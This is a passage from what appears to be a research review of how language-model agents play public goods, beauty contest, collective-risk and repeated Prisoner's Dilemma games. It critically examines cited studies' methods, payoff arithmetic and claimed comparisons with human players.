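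| Any economic reason | 86% | 92% |
| Encouraging cooperation | 92% | 28% |
| Nash equilibrium or rational self-interest | 4% | 36% |
| Benefiting from others' contributions | 0% | 28% |

Even the cooperative models cited economic reasons most of the time, usually that contributing would increase their payoff, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see a contrast between prosocial and self-interested reasoning. One Llama agent argued that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. The claim about its own earnings is wrong within a single round, because an agent in a group of seven gets back only 4.6 of the 20 tokens it contributes. It could be right over several rounds if others respond by contributing or rewarding more. Some of Llama's cooperation may therefore come from a mistake about its own payoff, and a model that cooperates for this reason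 might stop once it calculates correctly.

o1-preview made a related mistake. One of its agents concluded that contributing everything was best for it whatever the others did, based on a calculation for a group with only one member. By the formula in the prompt, a lone member gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes. As soon as a second member joins, each token returns only 0.8.

These texts are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did. An agent that contributes nothing will naturally write about free-riding, whatever led to the choice, so much of the contrast in the table would appear even if the stated reasons had no influence on the agents' choices. OpenAI's reasoning models do most of their reasoning in a hidden chain of thought, and the justification is a separate text. Sometimes the text doesn't match the action. In the last round, an o1-preview agent explained why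 it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

An agent's justifications may still affect its later decisions, because it sees the ones it wrote in the previous five rounds. This could help explain why o3-mini repeatedly gave nearly the same reasons and made the same contribution. Researchers could test this by changing the justifications in an agent's history and checking whether its contributions change.

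The agents' goal is also unclear. The payoffs exist only in the prompt, which contains no instruction to maximise them. But the example history includes each agent's rank, and a free-rider ranks above the contributors in its group unless sanctions change the order. Agents that treated the game as a contest would therefore have had a reason to contribute less, even if this lowered their own total in the long run.

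Finally, each group consisted of copies of one model, so when o1-mini's groups collapsed, its agents were responding only to each other. They might have contributed more if their partners had been more cooperative.

### Adding agents that always cooperate

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested how planted agents that always contributed everything affected the other players, which were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each group of ten players included zero, one or two planted agents and played ten rounds without punishment. After each round, the players saw either every individual contribution or only the group average. Some groups knew there would be ten rounds, while others were told the game would continue indefinitely. The researchers ran each combination of conditions three times, for a total of 108 games.

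The pot tripled, for an MPCR of 0.3, and players carried their wealth into the next round. Each player started with 10 tokens. If everyone always contributed everything, each would end with 590,490 tokens, while a group that never contributed would stay at 10 per player. Cooperation is therefore worth far more than in the games with sanctions.

Without planted cooperators, players began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and the estimated baseline contribution fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One planted cooperator almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points per round. Making individual contributions visible helped about as much as one planted cooperator. GPT-4.1's contributions started highest but fell fastest when there were no planted cooperators. Gemini's trend was 4.4 points per round better than the baseline, which suggests that its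 contributions would have risen even without planted cooperators. Hu and colleagues don't report a separate estimate for the effect of knowing when the game ends.

They also asked the players to predict the others' average contribution. With two planted cooperators, players contributed less relative to their own predictions, which they interpret as free-riding on the guaranteed contributions. But the same result could appear even if players didn't change their contributions. Suppose every ordinary player contributes 50%. With two planted cooperators contributing 100%, the average of the other nine players rises from 50% to 61%. A player who predicts this correctly and still contributes 50% is 11 points below their prediction.

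After round ten, Hu and colleagues gave each player 10 tokens for a single game with nine strangers. Players kept only their summaries of their beliefs from the earlier rounds. Cooperation mostly didn't carry over. Players from groups with planted cooperators invested no more, on average, than players from groups without them. Investment depended much more on the model. Gemini still invested a lot, DeepSeek about 4 tokens and GPT-4.1 very little.

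The paper concludes that the players had complied with a norm without internalising it. The test can't reliably distinguish compliance from internalisation, because it simultaneously removed the planted cooperators, erased most of the history and replaced a repeated game with a one-shot game. A conditional cooperator who expects little from strangers would also contribute less. A language model's weights also don't change while it plays, so anything it learned had to fit into the summary.

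GPT-4.1 was a partial exception. After playing with two planted cooperators and visible contributions, it contributed more than it expected others to, and it invested about 2 tokens more in the final game than its other results would predict. Hu and colleagues call its earlier generosity a chameleon effect, a show of altruism under scrutiny, and say its immediate return to self-interest confirms this. Their own estimate is evidence against this, because these were the GPT-4.1 players that kept some of their cooperation. But with only three games in each combination, the estimate could easily be due to chance.

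## One model family in both games under 360 settings

Comparing models from different developers mixes the effect of size with that of every other difference in training. Teo, an independent researcher in Singapore, avoided most of this problem by using a single family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from 2024, for both the beauty contest and the public goods game. The results appeared in June 2026 as a working draft. Teo varied five settings:

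| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters |
| Temperature | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 |
| Numerical precision | 4 or 8 bits per parameter |
| Training | Base or instruction-tuned |
| Framing | Neutral, cooperative or competitive |

This gives 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 360 combinations. Lower precision means storing each parameter with fewer bits, so a large model fits on a cheaper computer.

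In each setting, 24 groups of four agents played ten rounds of the public goods game with the usual payoffs. The benchmark was 96 people in St. Gallen, one of 16 participant pools in *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). The beauty contest had one round, 18 players and p = 2/3, and Teo collected 30 guesses per setting. The beauty contest prompt had only one version, so only the public goods game had all 360 settings.

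Teo compared whole distributions of contributions rather than averages, using two measures. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative shares. If 80% of agents but only 40% of people gave 10 tokens or less, it would be at least 0.4. The Wasserstein distance is how far contributions would have to move, on average, for the two distributions to match. The averages for each size ranged from 0.40 to 0.52 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and from 4.5 to 6.5 tokens for the Wasserstein distance.

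Teo concludes that no combination reproduces human play. But these figures are averages over about 60 combinations and ten rounds, so a few combinations may have come much closer, and the models may have started near the human level and then drifted away. Such drift appears in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, where open models played a game with the same payoffs. Eight of the eleven models started close to the human average of half the endowment, but none finished close to the human level of 15%.

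### What the settings changed

Instruction tuning had the largest effect on the opening contribution. Tuned models gave roughly 5 tokens more than base models, assuming Teo measured contributions as a share of the endowment, as the regression results suggest. Model size didn't affect the opening contribution, but larger models gave less in later rounds, with the largest giving about 2 tokens less than the smallest. Precision made no difference on average.

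Framing had no effect on average either, but competitive framing raised contributions in small models and lowered them in large ones. The competitive prompt also told the model to maximise its own earnings, so the larger models may have contributed less just because they were better at following that instruction.

Higher temperature widened the spread of first-round contributions, as expected. Temperature also changed the trend in contributions over the rounds about as strongly as instruction tuning did, which fits poorly with Teo's summary that temperature controls the noise.

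No setting reproduced the human trend. In St. Gallen, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, or about 8 tokens from the first round to the last. Average model contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. A few combinations declined, the steepest by 0.63 tokens per round, but all of them were 3B models with competitive framing.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies* also found no decline in contributions for ten of its eleven models. Contributions rose in seven, including Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, and stayed constant in three. They fell only in Qwen3-32B, from 15% of the endowment to nothing. That model is as large as Teo's largest but a generation newer.

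The effect of size is less stable. In Teo's games with neutral wording, the 7B model ended at 15.6 tokens and the 14B model at 12.5. The order was reversed in the benchmark, where the 7B model ended at 9.6 and the 14B model at 15.8.

### Does a larger model reason more deeply?

Teo explains these results by describing a model as a "static, category-retrieved" level-k player. Training ties a level of reasoning to each type of game, and larger models have higher levels. When the model recognises the type of game, it retrieves that level and keeps it, without revising its beliefs about the other players or working backwards from the last round. This explanation builds on Teo's earlier *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which divides human play into a strategic part and a structured deviation from it, and holds that models reproduce only the strategic part.

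The beauty contest gives only weak evidence that larger models guess lower. Teo reports that guesses fall as models get larger (p = 0.042), but only after excluding the 3B and 32B models, which break the order. The remaining four sizes can come in 4! = 24 orders, so if size makes no difference, the chance of a perfectly falling order is 1 in 24, or 0.042. This p-value would be correct if Teo had chosen those four sizes in advance. If a researcher can drop any two of six sizes after seeing the results, the chance of finding four in falling order rises to 207 in 720, or 29%.

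There was a good reason to drop the 3B model. Its average guess was 0.91 with 4-bit precision, 44.5 with 8-bit and 39.2 with 16-bit, so someone who ran only the 4-bit version might have concluded that it plays the equilibrium. But even with the 3B model excluded, being free to drop one of the other five sizes would produce a falling order by chance 14% of the time. The order also broke down at the lowest and highest temperatures.

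In the public goods game, Teo told the models what the other players would contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and asked for a contribution 20 times at each step. This resembles the contribution table that Fischbacher and colleagues gave their students. A model's slope is the number of extra tokens it gives for each extra token from the others. Across temperatures, the slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5B model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7B model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32B model. Teo gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the range for human conditional cooperators.

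The largest model clearly responds more than the smallest, but the estimates for the 7B model are too uncertain to place it firmly between them. Teo treats this slope as the counterpart of reasoning depth in the beauty contest, which seems wrong. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy in a single round, so a selfish player at level 1 or above would have a slope of zero. A slope of 0.6 is evidence that the model is reciprocating, or hoping others will reciprocate in later rounds, and it could do either without reasoning many steps ahead.

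### What a guess of 44.44 can mean

The 32B model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. The usual formula gives this guess a depth of log(44.44/50) ÷ log(2/3), or about 0.3, which is below level 1. By this measure, the largest model that Teo tested would be one of the shallowest reasoners.

But 44.44 is also 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after two rounds of eliminating dominated numbers. *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope* (2024) uses this elimination argument to explain how agents could reach the equilibrium in the same game. A model that eliminates numbers for two rounds and then guesses the upper limit has reasoned further than a level-1 player, but its last step is a mistake, because the limit is only the highest number that could still win.

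A level-2 player who expects level-0 players to choose 100 instead of 50 would also guess 44.44. Or the model may have memorised the number from one of the many explanations of the game. Each of these processes gives 44.44 every time, so more samples can't distinguish them. Changing the range or the fraction p would rule out a memorised number, but elimination and a level-2 guess from 100 give the same answer for any p below 1. One way to distinguish those two would be to tell the model what the other players are likely to choose.

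The 32B model's guess of 44.44 is still not a good one. The target among Nagel's students was 24.5, so the model would have missed by about 20 points, while a student who guessed the average of 36.7 would have missed by about 12.

### Flat contributions don't rule out updating

Teo infers from the lack of decline that models don't update their beliefs during the game. But contributions can also stay flat or rise when players respond to one another in every round. For example, if each player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what the others gave on average in the previous round (invented figures, with a slope like that of the 32B model), a group that starts at 10 tokens stays there, while one that starts at 5 rises to 7, then 8.2, and continues towards 10.

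Every group consisted of copies of the model with the same settings, so if none starts to free-ride, there is no free-riding to respond to. A better test would be to show the model an invented history in which the others contribute less and less, and see whether it also contributes less. Another would be to ask for its prediction after each round. Teo wrote a prompt for this, but bases the argument on contributions.

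Teo ran the beauty contest for only one round, so it provides no evidence on this point. For repeated versions, *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) reports that the average guess falls noticeably over the rounds, and all six of Kader and Lee's models also lowered their guesses. Models could produce this fall just by copying the previous target, but that would still be a response to earlier rounds.

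A model's beliefs may also change with little effect on what it does. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B play repeated games against opponents with a fixed strategy. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the models' own answers about the opponent. But when the researchers altered the internal activity to change the models' beliefs about the opponent, their choices changed only slightly.

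### The length of the game and its last round

To test whether models compute their strategy or retrieve it, Teo varied the prompt's description of the game's length. One version specified ten rounds, and another specified an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain. Smaller models and all base models contributed similar amounts in both versions.

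Teo attributes the 32B model's response to a memorised association between indefinite games and cooperation, but a player who calculated the payoffs could respond the same way. With grim trigger and full contributions, each player earns 32 tokens per round. A player who stops contributing gets 44 once and 20 from then on, so cooperating earns at least as much on average if the chance of another round is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5. At 80%, both explanations predict more cooperation. Comparing 80% with 20% would help distinguish them, because only a model that calculates should change its contribution.

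*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) provides some independent support for Teo's interpretation. It found that models, like people, cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when future interaction is possible, but that models apply such rules more rigidly than people and respond less to changes during the game.

Teo also added "This is the final round" to the prompt. The 32B model still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature, an exception Teo dismisses as noise. Teo takes this to mean that the model can't do backward induction, but keeping the tokens in the last round requires no induction because it is the dominant strategy. A player who contributes out of generosity would also ignore that strategy. The printed prompt is also confusing because it describes a ten-round game but shows the results of only two rounds before stating that the next is the last.

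Frontier models sometimes react to the last round. Affonso reports that Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from over 54% in round nine to zero in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 57%. Teo answers that such models are larger than those in the draft. That is fair, but it limits the thesis to Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, while the title refers to "LLM agents" in general.

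Size can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen3-32B also reacts to the last round. In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies*, the payoffs made cooperation the dominant strategy in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine but defected in 32% of last rounds. This is better evidence of retrieval than anything in Teo's draft, since a model that worked from the payoffs would have had no reason to defect. But it contradicts Teo's description of models that ignore which round they are in.

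### Punishment in the appendix

In a second set of games, players could pay 1 token after each round to take 3 from another player. Among people, this option raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In Teo's instruction-tuned models with neutral framing, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens at every model size.

At 1.5B, 7B and 14B, the models punished high contributors more than low contributors. Herrmann and colleagues found such antisocial punishment in some of their human groups too, and Teo explains it as free-riders retaliating against players who punished them. The models showed no sign of retaliation, since receiving punishment in one round hardly predicted giving it in the next. At 32B, the models punished low contributors more, which is more sensible, but this didn't raise contributions either.

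Calling the punishment a "fee", a "deduction" or "points" made no consistent difference, so the models weren't just reacting to a loaded word. The amounts of punishment are less certain because the program recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a model's answer. Teo therefore treats the measured level as a minimum.

### Why temperature can't stand in for a mixed population

A human group contains free-riders, conditional cooperators and people who reason to different depths. Teo argues that copies of one model lack these differences, and that a higher temperature only spreads their answers around a single level.

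Temperature (T) changes the probabilities a model assigns to its options by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If we treat each number as a single choice, a model that answers 22 90% of the time and 33 otherwise at T = 1 would split 84% to 16% at T = 1.3. But if nearly all the probability is on one answer, raising the temperature this much barely changes the split, which would explain why the 32B model guessed 44.44 even at 1.3.

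Results from other fields support this, although they differ on how much temperature affects responses. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words, found that the model's responses barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulates experiments from operations management, found that a higher temperature made the model's answers more varied and brought their distribution closer to the human one. Raising the temperature can therefore sometimes improve the fit to human data, but repeated samples from one model still don't represent different people.

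Teo goes too far in claiming that temperature cannot produce several levels at once. A model that splits its answers between 22 and 33 produces two peaks, and in a one-shot game these could look the same as the answers of a mixed population. The difference appears over repeated rounds, because a human free-rider is likely to free-ride again, while a model that gives little in one round because of a random draw may give a lot in the next.

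Teo suggests building the mixture from agents with different settings. In the public goods game, this raised the relative spread of contributions from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. This is a clear improvement, but only in matching the width of the distribution. A base model at high temperature may still not behave like any particular type of person over ten rounds.

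### The same choices from different processes

Teo concedes that the thesis describes the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. But "retrieved" is a claim about computation, and the model's choices alone are poor evidence for it.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) examines the internal workings of a base Qwen2.5 model, its instruction-tuned version and two other models. The models played 144 one-shot games with two players and two options each. The two Qwen models made almost the same choices, and a linear probe could detect which option the payoffs favoured in both. After controlling for the payoffs, the strength of this internal signal predicted the choice only in the tuned model, where a one-standard-deviation difference was associated with a difference of about five percentage points in choice probability. Two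 versions of one model can therefore make similar choices through different internal processes.

Ferraz and colleagues also fitted a level-k model to the choices. Both Qwen models came out near level 1, as did people, but the researchers note that such a fit doesn't show how deeply a model reasons internally.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and, unlike Teo, varied the payoffs systematically. Their game is a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, they keep what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability p.

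Contributing 2 per round adds up to a fair share of 20 and leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40 × (1 − p). The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5 and by exactly reaching the target when p is above 0.5. At p = 0, contributing costs the player money and helps nobody.

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and two models run without thinking, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. In groups made up of copies of the same model, all except Grok contributed about 18 to 21 units at both 10% and 90% risk. The table shows contributions when there was no risk, and the results when the prompt used neutral wording and said that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

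| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Strong risk aversion could explain why a player contributes as much at a 10% risk of catastrophe as at 90%, since the catastrophe takes everything, but not why a player contributes at zero risk. Neutral wording alone hardly changed the zero-risk contributions, but stating the goal almost eliminated them for Claude and Gemini. These two models therefore seem to contribute at zero risk by default, when nobody has given them a goal. With the goal stated, only Luna went from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk.

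In separate conversations, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether contributing the fair share and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same. An inability to compare the payoffs therefore does not fully explain their failure to adapt.

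This supports Teo's idea of a fixed response to a type of situation, but not the claim that models ignore what happens during the game. In games with scripted partners who always gave the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and risk explained almost none. Claude and Gemini nearly stopped contributing once the target was safe or out of reach. However, the models made the most profitable choice in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 that choice happened to be the fair share.

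Qwen3-235B did respond to the last round, and its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Players typically contributed 2 each for nine rounds, which brought the pot to 108 of the required 120, and then almost every player gave nothing in the last round. When the pot was exactly one round of fair shares short, Qwen3-235B withheld its contribution 92% of the time. It withheld as often when the group needed the money as when it didn't. As with Qwen3-32B's pointless defections, this looks more like a habit of defecting at the end than a calculation of what the last contribution was worth.

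## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in tournaments and against human data

It is easier to see what a model responds to in a two-player game, because there is only one other player. Early studies used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to test how models react to a defection, and their results seem to conflict.

### Unforgiving or nicer than humans?

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when the researchers changed the order and labels of the options.

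But GPT-4 would have scored lower by forgiving. The program cooperated in the last nine rounds whatever GPT-4 did, so the best reply was to defect every time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting in those rounds earns 45 points and cooperating earns 27. When told the program's plan in the prompt, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When told instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it forgave the program and returned to cooperation in round three.

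Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games, each repeated 100 times, against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds because Llama 2 handled longer histories badly. When Llama 2 was given the full history of play against an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds, but gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. This is the opposite of the memory curse, in which longer histories lower cooperation.

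Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated at most 40% of the time, but cooperated much more once that rate passed 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with the opponent that never defected, but cooperated less than 30% of the time with every other opponent. Grim trigger would produce the same jump. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates in only about ten of 100 rounds on average, because it stops cooperating after the opponent's first defection, which tends to come early. Llama 3 therefore resembles GPT-4 more than the paper's title suggests.

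The comparison with humans in that title is also shaky, because the human data come from games between people. Defecting against a person risks retaliation, but a random opponent never retaliates, so defecting in every round earns the most, however often the opponent cooperates. People might also cooperate with a random opponent before they realised that it was random.

### An evolutionary tournament

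In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another, and tit-for-tat won. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, added language models to such a tournament and let successful players multiply. The main version works as follows:

1. The population starts with 24 players, two for each of 12 strategies. Ten strategies are classic programs, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that chooses at random. The other two are language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google.
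2. Every player meets every other player, for a total of 276 matches. After each round, the match ends with a fixed probability, and no match lasts longer than 30 rounds.
3. The researchers' program divides each strategy's average points per move by the mean for all strategies, and squares the result.
4. It multiplies the strategy's number of players by this figure and rounds to a whole number. A strategy that rounds to zero dies out. The program then adds copies of the best strategy or removes players from the worst to get back to 24.
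5. The new population plays again, for a total of five phases.

A strategy with two players that scores 20% above the mean gets 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to three players. One that scores 10% above the mean gets 2.42 and stays at two.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played in two tournaments, and the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other five. The prompt gave the usual payoffs, the chance of the match ending and up to 20 earlier moves. It told the models to maximise their total score and to give their reasons before choosing.

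The chance that a match ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, which gives average lengths of about 10, 4 and 1.3 rounds. Another round is likely enough at 10% and 25% for grim trigger or tit-for-tat to make cooperation worthwhile, but not at 75%.

Two tournaments had special rules. In the mutation tournament, the program kept putting a random player back into the population. The last tournament had 20 players: four each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the random player and a "Bayesian" program that infers its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves.

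| Tournament | Chance of ending | Gemini: cooperation | OpenAI: cooperation | Gemini players, start → end | OpenAI players, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Older models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Newer models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Newer models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Newer models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 |
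| Newer models, mutation | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Last tournament | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 4 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 95.8% of the time and went from four players to five.

The models survived in every tournament but one, though they rarely did best. With the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, the Bayesian program grew from two players to seven. At 25%, the population with the newer models didn't change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium sweet spot, but rounding may be the reason. A strategy with two players gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the mean, and loses one only if it scores more than 13% below. The lack of change therefore shows only that all 12 strategies scored within that range. In a larger population, the same scores could have produced steady change.

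At 75%, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. By the fourth, only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat (tit-for-tat that opens with a defection) remained.

Gemini's cooperation fell from 85% to 77% to 2% as matches got shorter. Theory predicts a fall, so this is good evidence that Gemini responds to the chance of a match ending. Winning the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round is weaker evidence of skill, because a program that always defects would have played almost the same way, and none of the ten classic strategies did that. Gemini also won with a low score. Once only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat remained, nearly every round was mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation. The tournament rewards outscoring the others, even when everyone scores less.

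GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose from 87% to 96% as matches got shorter, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the model as collapsing into unconditional cooperation. It clearly failed to adapt, but it may not have become more inclined to cooperate. When each round has a 75% chance of ending the match, three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before there is any defection to punish. A model that always opens with cooperation and retaliates later would show the same rise.

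### Cooperation after each kind of round

Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They call this a strategic fingerprint. The table gives these percentages for three tournaments, and its last two rows show what the classic strategies would do.

| | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
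|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, last tournament | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, last tournament | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, last tournament | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
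| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although the paper describes them differently, GPT-4o mini and Gemini both mostly play like grim trigger. They almost always maintain mutual cooperation but seldom restore it after a defection. GPT-4o mini's high overall cooperation rate therefore depends on nobody defecting. GPT-4 and Llama 3 played similarly in the early studies, while Claude 3 Haiku is much more forgiving.

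GPT-4o mini forgave a defection more often than Gemini in every tournament they played, so the difference between them seems real. But a model's rate can vary widely between tournaments. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of the time in one and 47.3% in another with the same chance of ending, probably because it faced different opponents and histories.

The mix of opponents also affects average cooperation. If opponents defect less, more rounds follow mutual cooperation, which raises the average. This could explain why Gemini cooperated more in the last tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that it recognised more sophisticated players, but its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation was 99.2%, the same as before.

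Each tournament ran only once, so small differences such as three players against two could be luck. The text also overstates some of these differences. It reports that Gemini finished the mutation tournament with four players to OpenAI's two, but the population table shows three and two.

The models gave reasons for almost 32,000 moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these reasons guide the choices. In a 10% sample, 94% of Gemini's reasons and 76% of the OpenAI models' reasons mentioned the length of the match. The strongest example is from the 75% tournament, where Gemini miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated. Cooperation is consistent with that mistake, as it should be if the reasoning affects the choice. But of the 146 sampled reasons in that tournament that mentioned match length, this was the only one given for a cooperative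 move. A link between reasons and moves could also appear if the same underlying tendency produced both.

### Two other tournaments

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had language models play against 240 classical strategies, without evolution. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and were nice (they opened with cooperation), provocable (they retaliated) and generous (they sometimes forgave).

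This evidence is weak because the paper doesn't name the models. It also counts wins, which is a poor measure of success in this game. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, so it can't outscore its opponent in any match, yet it won Axelrod's tournament on total points.

The comparison with people has only ten participants, and the paper is inconsistent about whether models adapt faster or slower than people. The payoffs also look wrong. Against a fixed strategy, the best model reportedly cooperated 81.4% of the time and earned 4.25. If 4.25 is points per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can earn at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37.

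Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) with a protocol by Willis and colleagues in which models write strategies instead of choosing moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The researcher then simulated populations of 12 players. Half of the simulations had a balanced start, with four players of each attitude, and half started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. At each step, one player was copied, with a probability that depended on its score, and the copy replaced another player, until all players had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, each attitude would take over the population in a third of the simulations with a balanced start.

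With a balanced start and the standard prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% of 500 runs for three of the models and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researcher also used a prompt that disguised the game and one that had the model revise its strategies. Cooperative takeovers were the most common result with a balanced start in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

Zúñiga Bolívar calls this a cooperative bias, but it is little evidence of how a model would choose to play. The prompt assigned the attitudes, and cooperative strategies that retaliate are bound to do well in long matches. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated and earned about 1.06 points per round, while its cooperative ones earned 2.32. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies did better partly because they were less aggressive, cooperating 63% of the time with cooperative opponents. There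 can therefore still be a fair amount of cooperation after "aggressive" players take over.

Mistakes made cooperation more fragile. When 10% of moves flipped at random, aggressive takeovers became more common for all 12 combinations. When eight of the 12 players also started out aggressive, the aggressive attitude took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the combination. It would have taken over in 67% of runs if it had no advantage, and it exceeded that rate in only three combinations, two with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

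The paper treats Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for its finding that Gemini models are aggressive and OpenAI models are cooperative. When runs started with an aggressive majority and no moves were flipped, both Gemini models produced more aggressive takeovers than GPT-5.4 Mini with every prompt. But in balanced populations with the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in both studies, was indistinguishable from GPT-5.4 Mini. The two studies also measure different things, since a model can write an effective aggressive strategy and still cooperate when it chooses its own moves.

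### A similar average from different individuals

Unlike these tournaments, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can replace human subjects. It used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player makes one choice per round that applies to all of their neighbours. The players were arranged either in a grid of 625, with four neighbours each, or in an irregular network of 604, with two to 16 neighbours each. Each network also had a version in which the neighbours changed every round.

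The researchers first tried nine open models on the grid and kept a Llama 4 model because its average was closest to the human average. Some of the similarity in averages therefore results from this selection. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
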